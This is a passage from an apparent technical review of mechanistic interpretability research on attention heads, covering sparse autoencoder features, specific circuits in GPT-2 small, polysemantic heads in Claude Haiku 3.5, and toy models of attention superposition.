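| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
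| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |

On average, 80% of the features were interpretable. Two authors together judged 30 random features per layer. For each feature, they read the 20 texts with the highest activations, a sample of texts with lower ones, the tokens whose logits the feature raised, and the positions and heads it came from. They counted a feature as interpretable only if it showed a clear pattern throughout. They left out dead features, which fired on none of 100,000 inputs.

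With only 30 features per layer, the intervals are wide. Layer 8 does seem harder to interpret than layers 0, 2 and 4, but there is too little data to rank most of the other layers. The intervals also account only for sampling error, and other judges might have used a different standard for calling a feature interpretable.

The larger gap is the lack of a comparable figure for random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT as often as in those for neurons. Kissane and colleagues' standard was stricter, because a pattern also had to hold at lower activations. Even so, the 80% would be easier to interpret if the judges had also rated random directions, without knowing which were which.

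The loss recovered also overstates how good the reconstructions are. As the previous section explained, zero ablation is a harsh baseline, which raises the score of any reconstruction. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend reporting the raw losses as well.

#### Agreement with earlier work on heads

Many features matched roles that researchers had already found for attention heads by other methods. L3H0 contributed heavily to features that fire on repeated tokens. Features that predict a name already in the text came mainly from L9H6 and L9H9, two of the name-mover heads. A feature that lowers the logit of a word already in the text came mainly from L10H7, the copy-suppression head. L9H1, a successor head, contributed heavily to a feature that predicts "17" after "16".

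The researchers knew this earlier work, so they were more likely to notice familiar roles. But they also found an unexpected feature in layer 9, which predicts "half" in phrases such as "two and a half". One would expect neurons to make this prediction, because it depends on a combination of nearby tokens.

For each of the 144 heads, they also read the ten features in which that head's share was largest, and estimated from these lists that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

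### Long and short prefixes

GPT-2 small has several induction heads that look redundant, including L5H1 and L5H5 in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues compared the top ten features of each and found that many of L5H1's fired only when at least the last two tokens had appeared together earlier in the text. Such a feature predicts C after "A B C … A B", but does not fire if only B appeared before. This suggested that L5H1 needs a long matching prefix, while one token is enough for L5H5.

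They tested this without SAEs. On repeated random tokens, L5H5 had an induction score of about 0.7 when just one token matched. L5H1 scored below 0.3 for one matching token and above 0.7 for longer matches. The researchers then took examples from the training text with at least two matching tokens and replaced the earlier of the two with a random token, so that only one matched. L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's stayed at 0.43.

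In a random sample of text, when L5H1 attended strongly to a token other than the start marker, it was mostly performing induction with a long prefix. L5H5 was mostly matching a single token. So the difference also appears outside constructed sequences.

This fits Vig and Belinkov's observation that L5H1 attends to words in repeated phrases, since a repeated phrase provides the long match this head requires. It may also explain why L5H1 is missing from Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, which includes three other heads from layer 5. The sentences in that study repeat "John" without repeating the words before it.

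### The positional signal in the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues had left open what form the positional information in that circuit takes. In "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on information about the position of the first "John". This information could have been the name's absolute position, its distance from the second "John", or something else.

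Kissane and colleagues wrote the output of layer 5 at the second "John" as a sum of SAE features plus the reconstruction error, and ablated the features one at a time. Hundreds of features fired at this position in at least one sentence, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when ablated. All three fired on repeated tokens that had earlier stood next to "and". Two mattered when the repeated name had come before "and", as in the example, and the third when it had come after. The researchers therefore proposed that the signal is whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

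To test this without SAEs, they used activation patching. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from an altered sentence. On their scale, 100% is the logit difference of the unchanged model and 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero. In one version, they changed both names and added filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. This changed every position and distance but kept the name on the same side of "and", and the model kept 93% of the logit difference. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43%.

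The result held for other replacements, but to different degrees. The model kept 29% with "including", 35% with a comma, 47% with "with" and 68% with "plus". If the signal depended on "and" alone, these figures should all be close to zero. It seems more likely that the model represents something like the first and second names in a joined pair, and that "and" is the clearest marker of such a pair.

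This is probably the best evidence that SAEs can contribute to the study of heads. Ablation had found the right heads and shown that position mattered, but not what "position" meant. The SAE features suggested an answer, and an experiment that didn't depend on the SAE supported it.

#### Where the reconstruction breaks down

The SAEs for layers 5 and 6 worked well on these sentences, but not every layer's did. Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its SAE reconstruction. The average logit difference stayed about the same for layers 1 to 6 but dropped noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8.

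In layers 9 to 11 the logit difference rose, but the KL divergence from the original predictions was also high, so the reconstruction was changing the model's behaviour. The researchers suspect that these SAEs lack features for the negative name movers, whose removal also raises the logit difference. As a result, they could not trace the whole circuit through features, and the missing layers contain the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.

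They suggest that the middle layers use general features, such as "this token is a repeat", while the last layers need a separate feature for each name. Each name is rare in the training text, so an SAE has few chances to learn its feature. The layer 9 SAE recovers 83% of the loss on ordinary text, so a good average score can hide a failure on the task being studied.

### Queries, keys and separate heads

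An SAE trained on attention outputs describes what heads write, but not what determines where they attend. Kissane and colleagues list this as a limitation, though they did study one path through the QK circuits, from the outputs of layer 5, through the S-inhibition head L8H6, to the query of the name mover L9H9. They split the attention score for the second of the two names into terms for pairs of features, as in the double sum in the first section. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 sentences, and terms involving reconstruction error explained about 15%.

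The pairs also showed that "S-inhibition" describes only part of what L8H6 does. When the subject comes second, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave", the pairs lower L9H9's attention to "John". When the subject comes first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave", they instead raise its attention to "Mary", the correct answer.

Farrell's *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* more directly trained SAEs on the query and key vectors of single heads. It was a two-week project, and its results are exploratory. For GPT-2's previous-token head L4H11, most features depended on position, but each covered a range of 10 to 20 positions. In a two-layer model without neurons, almost every feature of a previous-token head matched a single position. In both models, attention patterns computed from the features still resembled the originals.

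For L5H1, the query features usually meant "I am X" and the key features "I follow X", where X is a token or a group of related tokens, as one would expect of an induction head. But the reconstruction was poor. On a prompt that repeated the start of the name "Dursley", L5H1's attention weight on the token to be copied was 0.63, but it was 0.13 when computed from the reconstructed queries and keys.

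The main obstacle in GPT-2 small was dead features, which often made up about 85% of the total. Farrell could avoid this only by letting around 500 features fire at once, far more than anyone would want to read. For the name mover head L9H9, the strongest pair of features was "a first name has appeared earlier" on the query side and "I am a first name" on the key side. This pair may explain why the head attends to names, but it does not explain why the head attends more to "Mary" than to "John", because it also had the largest dot product for "John".

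The same project showed that the number of active features can be misleading. In the induction head of the two-layer model, about 100 features were active at a time. For the "Dursley" prompt, the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.88 with all the key features. Removing the "I follow D" feature reduced this to 0.008, and keeping only that feature gave 0.78. A head with a hundred active features may therefore still be easy to interpret if nearly all of them are irrelevant to the prediction.

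Farrell saw no obvious difference between L5H1 and L5H7, another head in the same layer. This does not contradict the finding about prefixes, which came from comparing L5H1 with L5H5.

#### Rules for features of single heads

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* uses SAEs trained separately on the output of each head in GPT-2 small. It combines their features with an existing dictionary for the residual stream to look for rules that cover both the QK and OV circuits. For example, one feature in layer 0 fires at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. The researchers generated many such rules for each feature and predicted that it would fire whenever one of them matched. Around 100 rules approximated most features well, but the fit was worse in later layers.

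The test was fairly easy because it excluded weak activations, where Kissane and colleagues had found most of the false positives. For each feature, the positive examples were the 100 texts with the highest activations, and the negative examples were texts where the feature did not fire at all.

Some features also depend on a token being absent. One feature in layer 0 fires at "com" after "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" is present, it draws attention away from "://", and the feature's activation falls. On average, activations fell further with each copy of a distracting word added to the start of a text, from one copy to four. Estimates of how many features depend on absent tokens range from over a quarter to a majority within the same paper. A feature in L0H10 seems to depend on counting, since its activation tends to be higher when "games" occurs several times.

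A researcher who reads only the top examples will probably overlook an absence rule, because the distracting token doesn't appear in them. They might also describe the web-address feature in a way that fits every top example but wrongly predicts its behaviour on Twitter links.

### Comparison with supervised dictionaries

Nobody has a list of GPT-2's true features to compare an SAE with. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made a substitute for the indirect-object task. Earlier work had shown that the circuit uses three properties of a sentence: the indirect object, the subject, and which of them comes first. From 20,000 sentences, they computed a vector for each value of each property. For "Mary" as the indirect object it is

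u(Mary) = average activation when the indirect object is Mary − average activation over all sentences

The activation is approximately the overall average plus one vector for each property. Subtracting u(John) and adding u(Mary) changes the indirect object from "John" to "Mary" inside the model. For example, if the overall average is (1, 1), and the averages for "Mary" and "John" are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then u(Mary) is (2, 0) and u(John) is (0, 1), so the edit adds (2, −1). These supervised dictionaries let the researchers change one property while mostly preserving the others, which gave them a standard for judging SAEs.

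They trained some SAEs on activations from the indirect-object sentences and others on activations from ordinary text, in both cases using groups of heads with the same role in the circuit. Only the SAEs trained on the indirect-object sentences reconstructed the task's activations well enough for the model to still do the task. The failure of the SAEs trained on ordinary text fits the problems Kissane and colleagues had with the later layers.

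The harder test was whether editing features could control the model's predictions. The researchers removed one feature from an activation, added another, and checked whether the model predicted the same token as it would with the real activation from the changed sentence. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because replacing nearly all of it would also produce the right token without showing that the SAE had separated the properties. The standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionaries, and SAEs trained on ordinary text did worse still.

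Two newer types, the gated SAE and the top-k SAE, were competitive when trained on the task. The top-k SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations instead of using a penalty. An SAE with random, frozen directions did much worse, so the learned directions contributed to the result. Because the newer types did well, it is risky to reject all SAEs based on results from the standard type, which Kissane and colleagues used for GPT-2. In practice, though, researchers want to study behaviour they do not yet understand, so they cannot train an SAE on sentences chosen for a known task.

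#### Features that an SAE can miss or split

Makelov and colleagues also found a clear case in which SAEs miss information that a head uses. The query of the name mover L10H0 contains both the indirect object's name and the subject's name, and ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The researchers measured how well SAE features matched individual names with the F1 score, which combines a feature's precision and recall as a detector of that name:

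F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the best settings, the SAEs had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the indirect-object names, but for no more than 10% of the subject names, even though the subject features were causally important. The SAEs missed most of the subject features because the vectors for the indirect objects were slightly longer, so leaving those out would have increased the reconstruction error more. When the researchers shortened the indirect-object vectors, the SAEs learned more features for subjects.

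The SAEs had the opposite problem with word order. This property has only two values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more features, each active for a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common. SAEs trained with different random starting points or different data learned similar features more often than chance would predict, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many features could reach a lower loss than one with exactly two, even with unlimited data, so a lower training loss does not guarantee a better description.

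### The greater-than task

The greater-than task asks the model to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this ability in GPT-2 small to attention heads and to neurons that raise the logits of later years. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of seven heads in this circuit, including L5H1 and L5H5. They tried to change the starting year inside the model by exchanging as few as two features for those from a sentence with a different year. The prediction then matched the one produced by inserting that sentence's real activations 90% of the time, compared with 38% without any change. The years ran only from 1701 to 1720, which made this easier than changing names.

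Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* covers GPT-2's neurons, using cross-layer transcoders. These resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of the blocks of neurons instead of reconstructing their own input. Each feature can contribute to the predicted outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Goodfire trained the transcoders on 100 million tokens, with 49,152 features per layer and an average of 79 active at a time. The best version had a token accuracy of 59%, so it is only a rough copy of GPT-2.

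The researchers traced which features influenced the prediction for the sentence about 1711. Several clearly concerned numbers. One in layer 8 fired on the larger years in lists of dates, even when a year was in Roman numerals. But when they varied the starting year, it promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the input, so it would support "62" even after 1790. Another feature affected the prediction only when the starting year was 1711, though in ordinary text it fired before many kinds of small numbers. The 14th most influential of 137 features promoted earlier years.

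One unexpected feature promoted even numbers after odd ones. Its top examples in ordinary text included the word before "cons" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. The evidence for this is a set of examples and a pattern in the logits, without an ablation to confirm it.

Goodfire concludes that the method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of 2023, but gave a less clean result. All of the features came from one sentence, and averaging over many sentences might have removed some of the irrelevant ones. The approach also reveals little about attention heads, because transcoders replace the neurons and leave attention unchanged. The graph can show that information flows from "1711" to the final position, but not why any head attended to that year.

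### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Most SAE metrics are still indirect. Researchers measure reconstruction error and sparsity, ask people or language models to describe the examples that activate a feature most, or check whether single features can classify texts by a concept such as sentiment. Some use a model trained on a board game, whose board state gives a list of plausible features. Makelov and colleagues object that the model may not use the concepts that seem natural to people. Their test avoids much of this problem because earlier experiments showed that the three properties affect the circuit.

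This test, however, requires a supervised dictionary, which researchers can build only for a task they already understand, so it is available only where they need SAEs least. They have no such task for most of GPT-2's 144 heads, and it is unclear how far results from fixed sentence templates carry over to ordinary text. None of these metrics alone can show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, so some researchers also train SAEs on untrained networks as a control.

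Researchers can also study how later parts of the model use a feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposes two scores based on the QK circuits of the next layer. The first is high for a feature that, on the query side, concentrates attention on a few key features, and the second is high for a feature that attracts attention from many queries. Both scores are computed from the weights, so they do not depend on which texts a researcher reads. But a feature with a well-defined role in attention can still be hard to describe in words, so these scores can complement judgements of interpretability but not replace them.

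## Heads with several unrelated roles

An attention head is polysemantic if it has several unrelated roles and monosemantic if it has only one. Kissane and colleagues say that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. If they are right, most heads don't have a single role for a researcher to find.

Studies that used different texts had already described the same heads differently. On Wikipedia sentences, Vig and Belinkov saw L8H6 attend to items in lists, and L11H10 attend from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun. In the indirect-object task, L8H6 reduces the name movers' attention to the repeated name, and L11H10 lowers the logit of the correct name. Each head could have two roles, or one role that nobody has stated and that both descriptions capture only partly.

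### Several roles without superposition

Suppose a head copies digits and also completes web addresses. It adds the vector (1, 0) to the residual stream when it copies a digit and (0, 1) when it completes an address. A later component that takes the dot product with (1, 0) gets 1 for the digit and 0 for the address, so it can use the output of one role and ignore the other.

A polysemantic neuron always writes in the same direction, so the model needs other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Luger and colleagues point out that this is superposition by definition. A polysemantic head, one with several roles, may also be in superposition, but showing that takes separate evidence.

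The number of roles a head can have depends on how many dimensions each one needs. A head in GPT-2 small writes into at most 64 dimensions, so ten roles of six dimensions each would fit without overlapping, while a role that needed all 64 would leave no room for another. The roles also share one set of attention weights at each position, but this matters little if they apply at different places in a text.

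### Where the 90% comes from

For each head, one annotator examined the ten SAE features in which that head had the largest share. The annotator judged all ten to be closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads. Kissane and colleagues inferred that the other 130 (90.3%) perform at least two different tasks.

| Annotator's judgement of the ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
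| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Polysemantic | 118 |

The 14 include L4H11, the previous-token head, and L6H9, an induction head. The description of L8H1 as a head that copies prepositions is new. The annotator mostly did not know which heads earlier studies had described, so the agreement with those studies on L4H11 and L6H9 is some evidence that the method works.

The inference from features to roles depends on several assumptions, and Kissane and colleagues question most of them themselves.

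The annotator read only ten features per head, or about half a percent of them. A typical layer's dictionary has 24,576 features for 12 heads, which is about 2,000 per head including dead ones. The small sample mainly weakens the case for the 14 exceptions. If 5% of a head's features belonged to a second role, ten random features would miss that role 60% of the time. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence of a single role, and call their estimate a lower bound.

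The ranking also favours features that one head writes mostly by itself. If a head performs a role jointly with other heads, the features for that role rank low and the annotator may never see them. For some heads, the top features are a poor guide to what the head does. For example, the annotator described L1H8 as tracking long-range context, but L1H8 contributed very little to the features behind that description, so they may reveal more about other heads in layer 1.

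Errors in the SAEs may also be a problem, because a head counted as an exception only if all ten of its top features were related. On average, only 80% of the features in these SAEs were interpretable. If every head had exactly one role, and each of its top ten features independently had an 80% chance of being clear enough to recognise, only 11% of heads, or about 15 of the 144, would have ten clear features. The annotator found 14 exceptions, so the strict count alone is compatible with there being no polysemantic heads.

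The looser count is much better evidence. Under the same assumption, about 98 heads (68%) would have at most two unclear features, but the annotator found only 22 heads with at most two exceptions. This calculation is rough because a head's top features are not a random sample, but it suggests that SAE errors cannot explain most of the result.

 

Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have missed some monosemantic heads because the common theme was not visible in ten features or at the level of abstraction they used. This error would make 90% too high, so the figure is not strictly a lower bound. They give the example of L5H10, whose ten features all respond to the context and raise the logits of related tokens. The annotator classed it as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but the researchers note that it could equally be a general "context" head.

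The annotator reached the opposite verdict on L8H1 from similar evidence, counting its features for different prepositions, such as "with", "for" and "on", as one role. Each head seems to apply one template to many cases. The verdicts may differ only because "preposition" is a more familiar category than "whatever this text is about".

Most heads in GPT-2 small therefore probably have several roles at the level of description the annotator used, but the percentage that do would change at a different level.

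#### A check on L10H2

Kissane and colleagues confirmed one case without using SAEs. The top features of L10H2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses, such as the random-looking characters after "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote texts for each task, ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time, and measured the average change in loss. Ablating L10H2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

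No single rule obviously covers both behaviours. The head can copy a digit from earlier in the text, but if an address is new and random, it can only make address-like tokens more likely in general. The experiment would be more convincing with a control task on which ablating L10H2 made little difference. A stricter test would be to remove the directions for one behaviour and check that the other remains.

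L10H2 is also one of the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit. This could be a third role, or the head may copy names and digits in the same way.

#### Several roles are not a failed interpretation

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an interim report on the same inspection of GPT-2's heads as reporting "failed interpretation attempts for more than 90% heads in GPT-2". The inspection instead found that these heads perform at least two different tasks. L10H2 is one of them, and both of its known roles have short descriptions. Even for L7H5, which the annotator called highly polysemantic, some features formed a group about family relationships.

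The inspection sometimes failed, and the heads in layers 5 and 6, apart from the induction heads, were hard to interpret through their features. Kissane and colleagues did not count the heads that nobody could describe at all, so their 90% figure does not measure how many there were.

The wording matters because He and colleagues use the figure as evidence for attention superposition. They compare heads without a clear pattern to neurons without one, and cite successor heads that have several behaviours. But a head can have several roles without superposition, so neither point is enough by itself to show it. The 2026 workshop paper *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* treats polysemanticity and distributed computation as separate explanations for a head that looks uninterpretable.

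### Heads whose roles come apart

The evidence for several roles is stronger for some heads in other models. Gould and colleagues examined text where the successor head L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B mattered most for the prediction. They found that the head predicted successors, completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens, and predicted items later in a series, such as "third" after attending to "first". When completing one acronym, it attended to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD". The researchers emphasised successors and acronyms as two clearly distinct behaviours. Predicting a successor and predicting any later item are much more alike, so the same evidence could support two, three or four roles.

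Another example is L1H4 in a small model with four attention layers and no neurons. In 2023, researchers collected about 5 million rows of this head's attention patterns from 5,000 samples of web pages and code. They labelled a row if one simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. The head most often attended to a few preceding tokens, but it also performed induction. In code, it often attended from a line break and its indentation to an earlier line break with a larger indentation. The current token did not determine which behaviour occurred.

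To test whether these behaviours mattered, the researchers wrote prompts for each one. At the one position where the behaviour should occur, they made the head attend only to the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Average probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
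| Attending to preceding tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

The same change at other positions had little effect. This is better evidence than the ablation of L10H2, because it connects each behaviour to a particular attention pattern at a particular position. It does not explain how the head switches between behaviours, and the researchers made little progress on that question. They suspected that using one head for many purposes saves parameters.

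#### The line-width head

The clearest case so far comes from Claude Haiku 3.5. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model tracks the length of a line of text. One of the heads involved attends from a line break to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line. Luger and colleagues looked at this head on ordinary text and found two other roles. It joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", as described in the first section. It also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

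The three behaviours look different to a reader, but they might not differ inside the head. To check, the researchers collected the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where the head's output was largest. They plotted each set of high-dimensional vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. In all three plots, the years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters.

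PCA can separate behaviours along a direction that has no effect on the attention score, or miss a separation that lies in dimensions the plot leaves out. Luger and colleagues therefore use it to suggest hypotheses. Here the clusters agreed with the attention patterns, and the three behaviours covered most of the examples they read, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They have not determined whether it is also in superposition.

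### One role that resists a short description

The answer-selection head, also in Claude Haiku 3.5, looked at first like another polysemantic head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues had studied it on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, uses the name for any head that has this mechanism, whether or not it has others.

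None of the head's top examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and PCA showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. Luger and colleagues then examined the feature pairs behind its attention in several kinds of text, including a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. They found key-side features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and query-side features indicating that it was about to produce content that matched the mark. The head then copied what it attended to.

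Each kind of text activated different features. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have many roles that happen to share a template, or one general role, finding content the model is about to repeat.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one role, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and their description is too vague to test. With an exact rule for when content counts as "marked as relevant", they could check every example, but nobody has managed to write one.

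#### Why a single role can have high rank

A role that is simple to state can still need many dimensions. For example, a head that copies the attended content must write a different vector for each thing it copies, or later layers could not distinguish between them. Its OV circuit may therefore need most of the head's dimensions.

The same may be true of the QK circuit. He et al. trained thousands of small heads, each writing along a single direction, to replace the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell significantly when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, which suggests that even these narrow units need several dimensions to determine where they attend. Luger et al. think most single-purpose units may need only two to six dimensions, but some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

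High-rank roles also affect the 90% estimate, because an SAE splits each one into many features, as with the hundreds of induction features in the previous section. The annotator has to recognise what those features have in common. This is easy for an induction head, because researchers already know the rule, but a head with an unfamiliar high-rank role will look like a collection of unrelated features.

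### When two behaviours count as one role

The number of roles a head has depends partly on how much detail we include when describing them. A single description can cover any two behaviours if it is abstract enough. "Attends to something useful" fits nearly every head, but it predicts almost nothing. At the other extreme, we could say that an induction head has a separate role for every token it copies.

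A useful description can't be so broad that it fails to predict what the head does. When Kissane and colleagues checked descriptions of other heads on ordinary text, the results were messier than for L10H2, often because a description was too broad. For example, "succession" applied in many places where the head did nothing, because the true rule was succession for integers. In the terms of the first section, the broad description had low sensitivity. It seems reasonable to merge two behaviours only if the merged description predicts what the head does about as well as the separate ones.

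The line-width head's behavior does not fit the single rule that it joins the pieces of anything the tokenizer has split. This rule would cover both years and words, but not line breaks. It would also predict strong attention for 1987 to 1999, where the head attends only weakly.

Another criterion, which depends less on wording, uses the head's weights. Suppose the residual stream has three orthogonal features: "correct answer" (1, 0, 0), "relevant sentiment" (0, 1, 0) and "year" (0, 0, 1). If the key matrix maps (a, b, c) to (a + b, c), their keys are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every query gives the same score to the answer and the sentiment, so the head cannot distinguish them when computing attention scores, but it can distinguish both from the year.

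Luger and colleagues found roughly this in the real heads. In the answer-selection head, the features closest to "correct answer" after the key projection were other kinds of relevant content, even though they were nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream. The query side gave the same result. In the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature all concerned years. These results support one role for the answer-selection head and several for the line-width head, but no one has set a threshold for how similar features must be to count as one role. A full comparison would also have to include the OV circuit, because a head can attend to two things for the same reason and write unrelated information about them.

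Counting a head's roles is even harder because positions compete for attention. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A's keys higher scores than B's. Someone who studies one pair of tokens at a time would see two behaviours and miss the rule that connects them. Luger and colleagues do not know how often heads do this.

Dividing a head into directions does not settle how many roles it has either. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposed the matrices of GPT-2 small into singular directions and trained a mask to keep only those that matter for a task. For the indirect-object task, the mask kept about 9% of the directions, and the top prediction still matched the original model's 77% of the time. In the name mover L9H6, one direction gave positive values to names and negative values to words such as "went" and "gave". Another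 responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and a third responded to the first token of the text.

Ahmad and colleagues regard these as independent computations in one head, but telling names from actions and noticing new names could both be parts of moving a name, and the first-token direction may reflect the attention sink. The sentences all came from a single task, so they could hardly have revealed a role unrelated to it. The researchers acknowledge that they have not formally justified their assumption that singular directions correspond to meaningful subroutines, or established what each direction causes.

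Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test: replace a polysemantic head with several new heads that each perform one behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original output. For the line-width head, this would mean finding weights for three heads. Each would have its own softmax, so a head whose behaviour did not apply would need somewhere harmless to attend, such as an attention sink. As of May 2026, they had not run this test.

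A successful split would show that the behaviours can run separately, but not that they are different roles. For example, an induction head might be split into one head for names and another for all other tokens, but few researchers would say it had two roles.

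## Superposition in attention heads

Researchers use "superposition" for two claims about attention heads. Feature superposition means a head represents more features than it has dimensions, which in GPT-2 small means more than 64. Attention superposition means a layer has more attentional features than heads and spreads some of them over heads that also do other things. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a head could represent thousands of features and still perform a single function without other heads.

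### More features than dimensions

Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later component can read a feature by taking the dot product with its direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Each feature is read at half its strength, an error known as interference. If all three are present, they cancel out.

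Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each feature is present at a fraction p of positions, independently of the others, the average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Representing two features exactly and always reading the third as absent gives an average squared error of p. When p is 0.01, superposition has about 1/66 of that error, but when p is 0.5, its error is slightly larger. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes the same effect in trained toy models, where superposition appears once features are sparse enough. The features are then arranged in pairs, triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra.

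A head with 64 dimensions has room for many more features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 64 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√64, or 0.125. One other active feature therefore causes little interference, but 16 together cause about √16 × 0.125 = 0.5.

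There is good evidence that heads in GPT-2 small do this. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, strongly suppresses about 42,600 different tokens when it attends to them, although it writes into at most 64 dimensions. Only the few tokens that the head attends to at one time can interfere with each other, so these features are very sparse. The head's errors look like interference, because it sometimes suppresses a close variant more than the attended word. The number of separate features is probably far below 42,600, because related words have similar vectors, but the head would need 64 or fewer to avoid superposition.

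The QK circuit has a similar limit. According to *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), dividing the relations between tokens among several heads reduces interference when the model represents far more features than it has dimensions. This may be why many small heads often work better than a few large ones. Heads that are too small still fail because their rank is too low.

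Feature superposition also makes weights harder to interpret, a problem that *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies. In the example above, a weight vector that reads the first feature also responds to the other two with a strength of −0.5. A table computed from the weights would list those two connections even if the model did not use them.

### Rules that one head cannot follow

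The idea of attention superposition comes from toy models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "A … B, then C", such as "keep … in, then mind".

The researchers chose rules that started with the same token but ended differently, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head confuses these rules because its OV circuit reads only "keep". They called such rules OV-incoherent. When there were more of these rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, since the layer seemed to have too few heads for its rules.

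Two months later they corrected this. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes a simpler model with two heads and shows that two heads are enough for a large number of OV-incoherent rules, with no error. For example, take a vocabulary of 12 tokens, numbered 0 to 11, and five rules:

0 … 1, then 6;  0 … 2, then 7;  0 … 3, then 8;  0 … 4, then 9;  0 … 5, then 10

A copying head always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the token that would complete the rule, as if 0 had occurred. A negative copying head attends to 0 if it is in the text, and otherwise to the current token. It writes nothing when it attends to 0, and the exact opposite of the copying head's output when it attends to the current token. If each effect has a size of 10, the results at a final token of 2 are:

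| Text | Copying head's effect on 7 | Negative copying head attends to | Its effect on 7 | Total | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 0 11 2 | +10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.9995 |
| 4 8 11 2 | +10 | 2 | −10 | 0 | 0.083 |

In the second text the two effects cancel, so all 12 tokens are equally likely, as they should be. Because of the softmax, if the negative copying head gives a score of 20 to token 0, 10 to the current token and 0 to every other token, nearly all of its attention goes to token 0 when that token is present and to the current token otherwise.

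A sixth rule would need one more entry in each head's OV table but no extra head, so the number of rules doesn't determine how many heads the algorithm needs. It needs two, which together carry out one conditional, "complete the rule if 0 has occurred". In trained models the division was less clean, with each head implementing some of the rules. Even so, Anthropic's researchers were no longer certain that superposition was the best description.

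Studying either head alone would still be misleading. The copying head appears to predict 7 after every 2, which the full model does not do. The negative copying head appears to suppress 7 after 2, and its clearest examples would all be texts without a 0. Both descriptions are accurate and short, but neither includes the full model's rule.

### Two heads that divide the tokens between them

Other researchers tried a task in which the current token is always the same, so it does not matter that the OV circuit has no access to it. They called this OV-coherent superposition. Each text contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4 among irrelevant tokens and ends in 0. The model has to name the pair of signals, and there are ten possible unordered pairs. The task is difficult because what a head should write when it attends to one signal depends on the other.

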